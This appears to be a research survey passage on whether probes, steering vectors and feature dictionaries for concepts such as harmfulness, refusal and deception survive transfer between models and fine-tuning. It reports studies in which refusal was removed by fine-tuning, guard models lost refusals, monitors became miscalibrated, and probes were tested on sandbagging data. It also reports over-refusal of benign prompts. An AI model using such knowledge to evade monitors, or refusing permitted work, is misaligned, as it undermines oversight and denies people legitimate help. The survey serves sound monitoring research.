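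In the first model of the two-bit example, $(1,0)$ is both the probe for $a$ and the vector that changes $a$. The forward map takes $(1,0)$ to $(1,0)$, which changes $a$ correctly in the second model. The transposed reverse map takes it to $(1,-2)$, which is the correct probe for $a$ in the second model. For a rotation, the transpose of the reverse map equals the forward map, so both maps give the same vector.

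Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on the truthfulness and sentiment directions from their three instruction-tuned models, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They fitted the maps by ridge regression on 12,800 neutral texts without concept labels. The table gives the results for truthfulness. For probes, 1 means the transferred probe is as far above chance as the receiving model's own. For steering, 1 means the transferred difference of means works as well as the receiving model's own when their side effects are equal.

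| From → to | Probe, correct rule | Probe, steering rule | Steering, correct rule | Steering, probe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| LLaMA → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Qwen → LLaMA | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Gemma → LLaMA | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.62 | −0.13 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.69 | −0.03 |

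Using the wrong rule weakened steering in all 12 combinations of models and concept, and it harmed probes most when they were transferred to Gemma. With the correct rules, probes kept 81–91% of their above-chance AUC, while steering vectors kept 44–93% of their effect. Probes kept a larger percentage than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases.

This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the two percentages are not quite comparable. A probe with an AUC near the maximum of 1 can lose much of the separation between classes while its AUC barely falls. Probes kept 65–79% of the separation, which was higher than the steering figure in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also explained less of the variance on the concept texts (13–47%) than on neutral text (48–70%), so some of the loss in steering may come from errors in the maps.

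Sadeghi and Becker also tried transferring probes with rotations. The rotations worked about as well as the ridge maps in 10 of the 12 cases and worse for sentiment probes transferred to Gemma. They did not steer with rotations, so their study doesn't test the 92% result.

### Agreement that the method creates

A fitted map or a shared dictionary is designed to make two models look alike, and a flexible one can do so even when the models have little in common. The simplest control is to scramble the pairs and fit the map or dictionary again. In Murphy and Brostow's language models, rotations fitted on scrambled words produced side effects that did not correlate positively with the real ones. In the image classifiers, rotations fitted on scrambled pairs gave almost no increase for the intended class. The rotation therefore depended on real correspondences between words.

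Scrambling does not rule out memorised pairs, so the test also needs concepts that were not used in the fitting. Murphy and Brostow excluded test words that shared a stem with a training word and, for the image classifiers, training classes closely related to the test classes. Sadeghi and Becker went further and fitted their maps only on neutral text. They also compared each transferred difference of means with versions calculated from scrambled concept labels. In 10 of 12 cases, the real difference was closer to the receiving model's own direction than at least 95% of the scrambled versions were.

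The exceptions were the two sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma. They were almost perpendicular to Gemma's own difference of means, with cosines of −0.17 and −0.02, but still steered about 70% as well as it did. Gemma's own vector barely separates positive from negative reviews, with an AUC of 0.63, so most of its length probably has nothing to do with sentiment. Two vectors can therefore both steer sentiment despite having a low cosine, which makes a low cosine between a transferred vector and a model's own vector poor evidence that the two models represent a concept differently.

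Scrambled pairs are a low standard to beat, though, because they show what would happen if two models had nothing in common, and two models trained on human language will always have something in common. As in the study of the next-token detour, the baseline should be two models that differ only in their random seed. If a rotation between a masked and an autoregressive model trained on the same text mapped unseen concepts as well as a rotation between two masked models with different seeds, changing the objective would have affected those concepts no more than changing the seed.

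## Whether probes and feature dictionaries survive fine-tuning

A fine-tuned model inherits the coordinates of its base model. Researchers can therefore apply a probe or feature dictionary from the base model to the fine-tuned one without first fitting a map between the two, as they must for unrelated models. If the old probes still work, developers who monitor models with probes don't have to collect labelled examples and train new ones for every release.

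Reuse can fail in three ways. Suppose a probe for harmful requests gives two harmful prompts scores of 2 and 3, gives two harmless prompts −3 and −2, and flags every prompt that scores above 0. After fine-tuning, any of these may be lost:

- Calibration: all four scores rise by 4. Every harmful prompt still scores above every harmless one, so the AUC is still 1, but the probe now flags all four.
- Ranking: the scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap and the AUC falls, although a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model would still separate them.
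- The concept: no linear probe separates the prompts any more, not even one trained on the fine-tuned model.

AUC does not detect a loss of calibration, and it takes a new probe to tell a lost ranking from a lost concept.

### Harmful requests after distillation and instruction tuning

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then applied them unchanged to two models derived from each. One was the developer's own instruction-tuned model. The other was a distilled reasoning model, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples prepared with its larger model R1.

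The training prompts came from XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but the same question about a person is not. Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt absent from its training data. A second test used OR-Bench, with 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic ones.

To see how much fine-tuning had changed the activations, Tsatsos also calculated the difference of means between unsafe and safe prompts in each model, called the safety direction, and measured the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's:

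| Base model | Successor | Rotation | AUC change, XSTest | AUC change, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | −0.010 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Instruction-tuned | 33.6° | −0.006 | +0.016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | +0.042 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Instruction-tuned | 24.2° | +0.017 | +0.024 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | +0.011 |
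| Qwen2.5-14B | Instruction-tuned | 17.4° | +0.027 | +0.053 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | −0.015 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Instruction-tuned | 17.1° | +0.006 | +0.011 |

On the base models, the probes had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest and 0.67 to 0.84 on OR-Bench. The changes after transfer were small and had no clear relation to the angle.

The successors separate safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models do, and on XSTest a probe trained on the successor itself always beat the transferred one, by 0.006 to 0.033. The gains therefore do not mean that a transferred probe is better than a new one. A small real loss is also possible, because the 95% intervals for the distilled models on XSTest extend as low as −0.045, and these intervals are too narrow because the training sets overlap.

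Fine-tuning by distillation rotated the safety direction about as much as it rotated directions unrelated to safety. Tsatsos built 38 of these control directions in the same way as the safety direction, from labels such as whether a prompt starts with "How". The direction for prompt length rotated more than the safety direction in every model family.

The study does not cover reinforcement learning on its own because the available checkpoints had barely changed from the base model, so they could not show whether a probe still works after a substantial change. The average cosine similarity between a prompt's activation in these checkpoints and its activation in the base model was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models.

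### Why a 30° rotation costs so little

Suppose the activations of safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds with the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, and their centres are a distance $D$ apart. A probe along the line between the centres has a separation of $d' = D/\sigma$. If the line rotates by an angle $\theta$ and the probe stays where it is, the centres are only $D\cos\theta$ apart in the probe's scores, while the spread is unchanged. The separation becomes $d'\cos\theta$. For bell-shaped clouds, separation and AUC are related by

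$$\mathrm{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

If fine-tuning rotates a concept's direction by 30°, the old probe keeps 87% of the separation, since $\cos 30° \approx 0.87$. If a new probe would have an AUC of 0.92, the old one would still have about 0.89, and even after a rotation of 60° it would have 0.76.

The probes did better than this on the distilled models. Given the measured angles, they should have kept 82% to 86% of the separation available to a new probe, but they kept 88% to 98%. One possible reason is that the clouds are not round. Suppose a probe reads only the first of two coordinates, and the class centres are 2 apart in that coordinate. Fine-tuning then moves the centres 1.15 apart in the second coordinate as well, which rotates the line between them by 30° but doesn't change the probe's scores. If the noise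 in the second coordinate is twice as large as in the first, a new probe gains little by using both, and the old probe keeps 96% of the new probe's separation.

Tsatsos calls this pattern exploratory because it is based on four distilled models. In the instruction-tuned models, the probes transferred better than the angle predicts in two cases and worse in the other two. The evidence is stronger for the practical conclusion that the angle between two models' concept directions is a poor way to judge whether a probe will transfer, and that testing the probe directly is better.

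### What the transferred probes read

A probe may still work after fine-tuning because it responds to words in the prompt, which fine-tuning cannot change. Tsatsos therefore trained classifiers on the text alone. The best one used short sequences of characters and had an AUC of 0.73 on XSTest, 0.15 to 0.20 below the base models' probes. On OR-Bench, the gap ranged from 0.03 to 0.20 and was smallest for Llama.

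At their default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. But they also flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful. The probes seem to respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds, so a monitor built this way would block many legitimate requests.

On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts, although the AUC hardly changed. This suggests that the scores shifted upwards but stayed in much the same order, which is a loss of calibration. Calibration can also fail without fine-tuning. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts, it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic OR-Bench prompts on the same base models.

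Transfer is less reliable for some other kinds of information. Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025), in *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, studied questions that instruction-tuned models usually refuse, such as the average IQ of people in an occupation. They trained probes to predict a base model's answer from its activation for a neutral sentence about the occupation. They then applied the probes to the instruction-tuned versions to predict the answers these models gave to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusal.

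For many questions about countries and occupations, the transferred probes did about as well as new probes trained on the instruction-tuned model. They often did much worse for political figures and invented names. In many of those cases the new probes also did badly, so the poor result does not show that fine-tuning had moved or removed the information. The jailbroken answers may not have depended on any information the probe could decode from the neutral sentence.

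### Frozen thresholds

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested probes after fine-tuning designed to remove refusal. They first trained a probe on each of six safety-trained models to distinguish harmful from benign prompts. They then fine-tuned the models on up to 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, which brought refusal close to zero.

After fine-tuning on 100 examples, the frozen probes had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.995 across 72 combinations of model, layer and training run. In 67 of these, they beat a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. But the probe's accuracy at its original threshold was 60% or less in 49 of the 72. Accuracy was lower where the probe's average score had moved further, with a rank correlation of −0.80.

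Developers can sometimes correct a shifted threshold without new harmful examples by running benign prompts through the fine-tuned model and setting the threshold above most of their scores. When Lee and colleagues recalibrated with benign prompts alone, accuracy ranged from 45% to 97%. Calling every prompt harmful would have scored 67%, because two-thirds of the test prompts were harmful.

The surviving AUC is also weak evidence about whether the model is still safe, since these models had almost stopped refusing. Three base models without any safety training separated the same prompts nearly as well (AUC 0.91 to 0.94) as their safety-trained versions (0.95 to 0.98). The distinction between harmful and benign prompts seems to come mostly from pretraining, and fine-tuning can stop it from triggering refusals without erasing it.

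A probe depends less on a model's exact coordinates if it represents each activation by its similarities to the activations of a fixed set of reference texts, called anchors. If fine-tuning rotates all activations together, these similarities stay the same. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) trained probes on Qwen models and then fine-tuned the models on refusal data. One type of anchored probe held up better than standard probes.

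A probe's individual verdicts can also change without much change in its average score. Two probes that are each 90% accurate may disagree on as many as 20% of prompts. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) examined the rounding differences from changing the batch size or numerical precision, a much smaller disturbance than fine-tuning. The share of verdicts that changed was still two to nine times as large as the change in accuracy. A developer who moves a probe to a new release would learn more from comparing its verdicts prompt by prompt than from comparing average scores.

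### Guard models after benign fine-tuning

Guard models are language models trained to classify requests or answers as harmful. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three of them as a company might when adapting a model to its own field.

 The training data were 2,000 harmless instructions with answers. Hossain and colleagues then counted refusals on 20 harmful prompts and measured how far apart harmful and benign prompts lay in the last layer. The Fisher score is the distance between the two class means divided by the spread within the classes:

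| Guard model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Fisher score before | Fisher score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 85% | 0% | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| WildGuard | 35% | 5% | 0.97 | 1.01 |
| LlamaGuard-3 | 5% | 15% | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Hossain and colleagues interpret the result for Granite Guardian as a complete collapse of the boundary between harmful and benign prompts, which would mean the model had lost the concept itself. But the distance between the class means, the CKA with the original model and the cosine with the original activations were also exactly 0.00. Even two random groups of prompts would normally have slightly different means. These zeros suggest a broken network or a failed calculation at least as much as the loss of one concept.

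WildGuard is a clearer case because it refused less after fine-tuning even though its classes were as well separated as before, relative to their spread. In a larger test, the success rate of harmful prompts rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. The model apparently still distinguished the prompts but used that information less often, as in the models that Lee and colleagues attacked.

The refusal counts are weak evidence for LlamaGuard-3. They come from matching keywords in the answers, and 90% of its answers matched neither refusal nor compliance even before fine-tuning. With only 20 prompts, its rise from 5% to 15% is a difference of two answers.

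### Deception in new settings

A probe can also rank examples less well when the model stays the same and only the task changes. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUCs were 0.87 and 0.71 on two insider trading datasets and 0.61 on a dataset about sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test).

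The information was still present, since probes trained on the new datasets had AUCs of 0.87 to 0.95, even using only the 100 largest principal components of the role-playing activations. The original probe had learned a direction that separated honest from deceptive role-play but did not generalize to the new datasets.

Yoo and Skapars then looked for components that would transfer to the new datasets. They used labelled examples from each one to choose 8 to 15 of the 100 components, but trained the probe's weights only on role-playing data. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 on the harder insider-trading dataset and from 0.61 to 0.83 on sandbagging. Choosing the components the original probe relied on most did not give this improvement, probably because they reflected details of the role-playing scenarios.

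A developer may have no labelled examples of the deception they want to detect, so Yoo and Skapars asked a language model to describe what each component distinguished and to judge whether that distinction would apply in other settings. Using the 19 highest-rated components raised the AUC to 0.88 for insider trading but only to 0.66 for sandbagging.

Better results on new topics can be misleading if the format stays the same. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed one template, so the probe may have learned the template rather than anything about deception.

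How well a probe generalises also depends on the model. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a factual question correctly, then applied them to other question sets. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common outcome. In Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-1.7B, the probes did worse on average than guessing that way.

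### Base dictionaries in chat models

Fine-tuning can disrupt a sparse autoencoder in more ways than a probe, because the autoencoder has to reconstruct the whole activation, not just one direction. In an early test in 2024, researchers replaced the activations in a middle layer of Mistral-7B's chat version with reconstructions from a dictionary trained on the base model. According to Tsatsos, this preserved 98.85% of the chat model's predictive performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. The researchers excluded unusually large activations, which made up less than 1% of the total. The same approach failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose base and chat models have unusually different weights.

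In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of changing the model and changing the text. They trained dictionaries on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using ordinary pretraining text. Testing the dictionaries on conversations, still with the base models, increased the unexplained variance by about 5%. Switching to the chat models as well added only 2–3%. Most of the loss therefore came from the change of text, and a developer could reduce that part of the loss by including conversations in the dictionary's training data.

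Good reconstruction does not mean that the same features are active. Galichin and colleagues ran identical text through each base model and its chat version and selected the tokens whose two activations had a cosine below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. For these, they calculated two ratios:

$$\mathrm{ER} = \frac{\|h_{\text{chat}} - \hat h_{\text{chat}}\|^2}{\|h_{\text{chat}} - h_{\text{base}}\|^2}, \qquad \mathrm{IR} = \frac{|F_{\text{base}}\cap F_{\text{chat}}|}{|F_{\text{base}}\cup F_{\text{chat}}|}.$$

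Here $\hat h_{\text{chat}}$ is the dictionary's reconstruction of the chat model's activation, and $F_{\text{base}}$ and $F_{\text{chat}}$ are the sets of features active in each model. The first ratio was 0.3 to 0.7, so the dictionary captured at least part of what fine-tuning had changed. The second was 0.1 to 0.5, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of the 100 features the dictionary uses per activation.

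Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift, meaning that fine-tuning changes when existing features are active instead of creating new ones. But some of the turnover may come from the dictionary. It keeps only the 100 strongest features, so a small change in the activation can replace one feature with another.

A test on refusal gives better evidence that base features acquire new roles. Galichin and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and tried to rebuild it from 64 features of the base dictionary. They made two selections, one of the features that responded most to harmful requests in the chat model and one of those that responded most in the base model. Only 5 features appeared in both.

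| Features chosen from | Cosine with refusal direction | Safe answers after removing the rebuilt direction | Refusals of harmless requests after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.51 | about 10% | about 50% |
| Base model | 0.34 | about 70% | under 5% |

A dictionary trained before the model learned to refuse can therefore supply the features that make up a working refusal direction, but finding the right ones requires the chat model's activations. The labels researchers gave these features in the base model may no longer describe what they do. The result also doesn't rule out that fine-tuning added new features, because the rebuilt direction accounts for only about a quarter of the original's squared length.

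### Poor reconstruction and a working feature

A dictionary can also contain a useful feature even if it reconstructs a model's activations poorly. Kazei applied a dictionary trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B to the instruction-tuned version, using questions that the model refused or answered wrongly. The dictionary explained only half the variance in the activations. One of its features was active on every refusal and promoted "As", the word that usually begins the model's refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff"). Adding this feature's vector to the last activation before the answer changed the first word to a typical refusal opening in 30 out of 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly.

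Only about 30% of the complete answers became refusals, though, and forcing the model to begin with "As" produced refusals 37% of the time. The feature controls the opening word more than the decision to refuse. Kazei also added the feature just before the output head, where any vector that favours "As" should have this effect. One vector from the base dictionary still works after instruction tuning, but this is weak evidence that the other features do. For example, a feature for apologies was active on 97% of refusals, but adding it never made the model open with an apology.

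### Adapting an old dictionary

If a dictionary no longer fits, developers can train it a little further on the new model's activations, which takes much less training than starting again. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, tested what this further training restores. They trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five rounds on text that each model had generated in the previous round. As a control, they trained copies of the models for the same amount on real text.

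The original dictionaries fitted models trained on their own output progressively worse than the controls. Further training of the dictionaries removed most of this gap in reconstruction. But in Pythia, probes that could use only one, two or five features remained worse than in the control, while probes that could use all the features recovered. The information was still in the dictionary but had spread over more features. In Gemma, the results varied between layers and measures.

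Gupte and colleagues explain how this can happen with a simplified, linear dictionary. If its feature vectors are perpendicular columns of length one in a matrix $W$, it reconstructs an activation as $WW^\top h$. Rotating the features among themselves by a matrix $Q$ gives

$$(WQ)(WQ)^\top = WQQ^\top W^\top = WW^\top,$$

so the reconstruction is exactly the same. Suppose one feature measures harmfulness, $a$, and another measures something unrelated, $b$. After a rotation by 45°, the features are $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2$. Neither is a clean measure of harmfulness, although a probe that uses both can still recover it. Real sparse autoencoders penalise or limit the number of active features, which makes some rotations costly, so the argument shows only that such mixing is possible. A developer who adapts a dictionary to a new release still has to check what its individual features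 respond to, even when it reconstructs the activations as well as before.

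## Safety concepts under different training methods and in other kinds of model

A probe for harmful requests can keep working after fine-tuning even if the model uses the information differently. Refusal is the best-studied safety concept. Base models seldom refuse, so refusal must come mostly from later training, for which developers can choose among several objectives. If the objective matters, models trained to refuse with different objectives should differ in their internal representations. Switching from autoregressive to masked or contrastive pretraining is a larger change, but there is much less evidence about how it affects safety concepts.

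### Three ways to teach refusal

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three methods on each model. The first was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The second was reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, in which each example answer first explains why the request is safe or harmful. The third was odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely than the rejected one.

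The runs used the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes over the data, but their training data only partly overlapped. Both kinds of supervised fine-tuning used the same 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them about safety. ORPO needs a rejected answer for every prompt, so its training set had 11,179 prompts from the safety collection and apparently none of the 16,000 ordinary instructions. Any distinctive result for ORPO could therefore come from its larger share of safety examples. ORPO also had fewer updates, about 260 compared with 470 for the others, given three passes in batches of 128. The Qwen runs also differed in the model's thinking mode, which was on only for reasoning-augmented training.

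In each trained model, Nguyen and colleagues computed the difference of means between harmful and harmless prompts. In all three families, the directions after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than either was to the direction after reasoning-augmented training. They then measured how much individual attention heads and feed-forward blocks contributed to the choice between refusing and complying:

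| Model | Supervised | Reasoning-augmented | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | One attention head stands out | One feed-forward block stands out | Spread over feed-forward blocks |
| Gemma | Spread evenly over both kinds | Uneven, mostly feed-forward blocks | Spread evenly over both kinds |
| Qwen | Mostly feed-forward blocks | Mostly feed-forward blocks | Mostly feed-forward blocks |

After reasoning-augmented training, models in every family relied on feed-forward blocks. But Qwen relied on them after all three training methods, so the evidence that reasoning-augmented training causes this reliance comes only from Llama and Gemma.

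Noise is one reason for caution. Resampling the prompts gave unstable rankings of Gemma's components after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO, with rank correlations of 0.45 and 0.39, and no second training run with another seed shows how much the results vary by chance. Another reason is that Gemma and Qwen write out their reasoning before they answer after reasoning-augmented training. If the activations come from the end of the prompt, as is usual, they precede the reasoning in these models but immediately precede the answer in the others. The directions might then differ because the models compute whether to refuse at different times, even if they represent refusal in the same way.

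The training methods produced different behaviour. On 420 harmful prompts, the models gave harmful answers 7–34% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 4–8% after reasoning-augmented training and 0–4% after ORPO. They also refused harmless prompts that sound dangerous 36–62% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 1–43% after reasoning-augmented training and 32–34% after ORPO.

### Preference training and readability

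*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared six preference-training methods on three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. It studied general preferences between answers, not refusal. Its linear probe had to distinguish $x_c - x_r$ from $x_r - x_c$, where $x_c$ and $x_r$ are the final activations for the preferred and rejected answers to a prompt.

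Preferences became easier to read after KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and after GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a prompt against their average. They stayed about as readable after SimPO and after PPO, another form of reinforcement learning. They became harder to read in Llama and Qwen after DPO and ORPO.

DPO and SimPO offer the most informative comparison because both used the same pairs of answers. Their losses are also similar, except that SimPO does not compare the model with its starting point. Only DPO made preferences harder to read, which suggests that a fairly small change in the loss can matter, unless other training settings explain the difference. Sinha and colleagues suggest that methods which directly optimise the difference between two answers distort the representation, while methods such as SimPO improve the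 model iteratively. This explanation doesn't distinguish SimPO from DPO, since SimPO also learns directly from fixed pairs.

Preferences may have become harder to read after ORPO simply because the training damaged the models generally. Llama's average score on a conversation test fell from 6.33 to 2.12 after ORPO, and Qwen's fell from 7.35 to 5.41.

### Refusal in the OLMo checkpoints

The developers of OLMo-2 released checkpoints of the 1-billion-parameter model after each stage of training, so researchers can see when a refusal direction appears. In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) examined the base model, the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, and the final release. For each one, he computed the difference-of-means direction and tested, on 60 harmful prompts, whether intervening on it changed how often the model refused.

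The intervention had almost no effect in the base model, a clear effect after supervised fine-tuning, and a larger effect at the later checkpoints. The directions from supervised fine-tuning onwards were closely aligned with the one in the final release.

The result for the base model is less informative than it looks because the model hardly ever refused, so there was little refusal for any direction to influence. The model may still have distinguished harmful from harmless prompts, as the base models that Lee, Lee and colleagues tested did. Supervised fine-tuning plausibly linked refusal to a distinction the model could already make.

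The close alignment after that stage doesn't necessarily contradict the differences that Nguyen and colleagues found between methods. Each OLMo stage starts from the previous one and inherits its refusal direction, whereas Nguyen and colleagues applied each method separately to the original model. The OLMo checkpoints show that DPO and reinforcement learning can leave an existing direction mostly in place, but not whether either method would have produced the same direction without supervised fine-tuning first. Labunets notes that the stages differ in their data and optimisation history as well as in their objectives.

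### Refusals that begin with the same word

Refusals cover many topics, from weapons to fraud, so it is odd that a single direction should have so much influence on them. Labunets traces this to the first word of the refusals in the training data. Let $h$ be the last activation for a harmful prompt, $w_k$ the output vector of token $k$, $p_k$ its predicted probability and $r$ the first token of the refusal. The cross-entropy loss pushes $h$ by

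$$\Delta h = \eta\Big(w_r - \sum_k p_k w_k\Big).$$

If every refusal begins with "I", the term $w_r$ is the same for a prompt about weapons as for one about fraud, so all the activations get a push in a shared direction. Training changes the model's activations only through its weights, so the formula gives the change that would reduce the loss, not necessarily the change that occurs.

The stable rank can measure the spread of these pushes. It is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. For a table of the first word of each refusal, the stable rank equals 1 divided by the share of the most common word. It is 1.25 if 80% of refusals begin with "I", and 4 if refusals are split equally among four first words.

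Labunets fine-tuned OLMo to refuse 40 chemistry questions, using sets of refusals that had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first words across the set. The questions and the loss stayed the same. When the first words were more varied, the activations for refused prompts spread over more directions, and the main direction had less influence on refusal.

The wording of the training data partly determines how concentrated refusal is, even when the objective is fixed. However, the evidence comes from one small model and few prompts, and the mechanism is only a partial explanation. In a middle layer, the leading direction of the simulated training updates had an average absolute cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

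### The same objective after different pretraining

Data from much earlier in training can also matter. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) took six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2 model with 1 billion parameters and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens of pretraining text. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages, and another on descriptions of harmful situations, with unsafe draft answers and criticism of them. After identical supervised fine-tuning, all six scored within about a point of one another on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

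The two copies diverged after the same DPO training, which rewarded general helpfulness. Refusal of harmful requests fell by 32.2 percentage points in the web copy and by 24.0 in the safety copy. In a separate test with GRPO, both copies learned to find greatest common divisors equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and by 6.1 in the safety copy. Neither kind of training was about safety, so the loss of refusal was a side effect.

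Most of the protection from the safety text disappeared when other web text followed it in training. Even when the safety text came last, its effect shrank as it became a smaller part of pretraining, to about half a point in a model that had already been trained on 4 trillion tokens. The copy trained on the safety text also refused more harmless requests.

Lu and colleagues measured behaviour and did not compare refusal directions. But their result complicates any comparison of fine-tuning objectives across public models. Two models that look the same before a training stage can respond differently to it because their earlier training data differed.

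### Features that look new in chat models

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Each feature in the crosscoder has one vector for each model. Judged by the relative lengths of these vectors, 3,176 features existed only in the chat model.

Most of them were artefacts. To keep few features active, the standard crosscoder adds this penalty to its loss:

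$$\lambda \sum_j f_j\big(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\big)$$

The penalty can make a shared concept look new in two ways. The first is by shrinking a weak vector to zero. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model, with $f = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.3$. The best length $d$ for a vector of strength $b$ minimises $(b-d)^2 + 0.3\,d$, which gives $d = b - 0.15$, or zero if that is negative. The chat vector therefore gets a length of 0.85 and the base vector gets zero, so the concept looks new in the chat model even though the base model has it too.

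The second way is by splitting a concept. The crosscoder can represent the concept with one shared feature, or with one feature for the chat model and another for the base model. The two separate features are active on the same text, and their total penalty is the same as for the shared feature, so the penalty does not discourage the split.

To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues tested how well a supposedly new feature explains the base model's activations when rescaled:

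$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\big\|^2$$

They calculated $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and divided the base model's value by it. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it. They applied this test separately to the part of the base activation that the crosscoder reconstructed and to the part it missed, because splitting leaves traces in the reconstructed part and shrinking leaves them in the missed part.

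They also trained a crosscoder with a different rule, BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch. It doesn't penalize vector length, so training no longer pushes weak vectors to shrink, and splitting a concept uses two of the limited places instead of one. Most of the features that looked new in this crosscoder passed the test.

The remaining features were easy to interpret. Several were related to refusal, each with a different trigger, such as requests for harmful instructions or remarks based on stereotypes. Others responded to false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings, missing information or the requested length of an answer.

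These features also matter for the chat model's predictions. Minder and colleagues added sets of them to the base model's activations, ran the result through the later layers of the chat model and measured how much closer the features brought the predictions to the chat model's normal ones. Of the 3,176 features ranked as most chat-specific in the BatchTopK crosscoder, the top half closed 50% of the gap in the first few words of an answer and the bottom half only 6%. But over whole answers, the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its features together, so the list of differences is far from complete.

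About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the special markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. A base model has probably learned little about these markers, so some features may look new because of where they are active. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new places. Galichin and colleagues call the second case feature drift.

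### A refusal direction in masked diffusion models

All the models discussed so far are autoregressive. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) looked for a refusal direction in three masked diffusion models, two versions of LLaDA and MMaDA. They computed the direction as the difference in mean activations between harmful prompts that the model refused and ordinary instructions. Intervening on this one direction had a large effect on refusal in both versions of LLaDA. The effect was smaller in MMaDA, which refused only 26% of harmful prompts before the intervention. This result and the steering of single features in DLM-Scope show that steering does not depend on autoregressive training.

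In LLaDA, the direction could also be extracted from the fixed markers that start every conversation, before the user's prompt. This is impossible in an autoregressive model, where the activations at these markers depend only on earlier text. That text is the same for every prompt, so the difference of means there is exactly zero. LLaDA's markers can attend to the prompt, and directions taken from them worked about as well as those taken from after it. Bidirectional attention makes this possible, so the same could in principle be done in any model with such attention, whatever its loss.

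Shnaidman and colleagues also tested whether the direction transfers between languages and models. In LLaDA, a direction found with English prompts worked on Chinese prompts, and vice versa. But when they applied the LLaDA direction to the autoregressive Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refusal did not measurably change. They concluded that the direction reflects representations specific to masked diffusion models.

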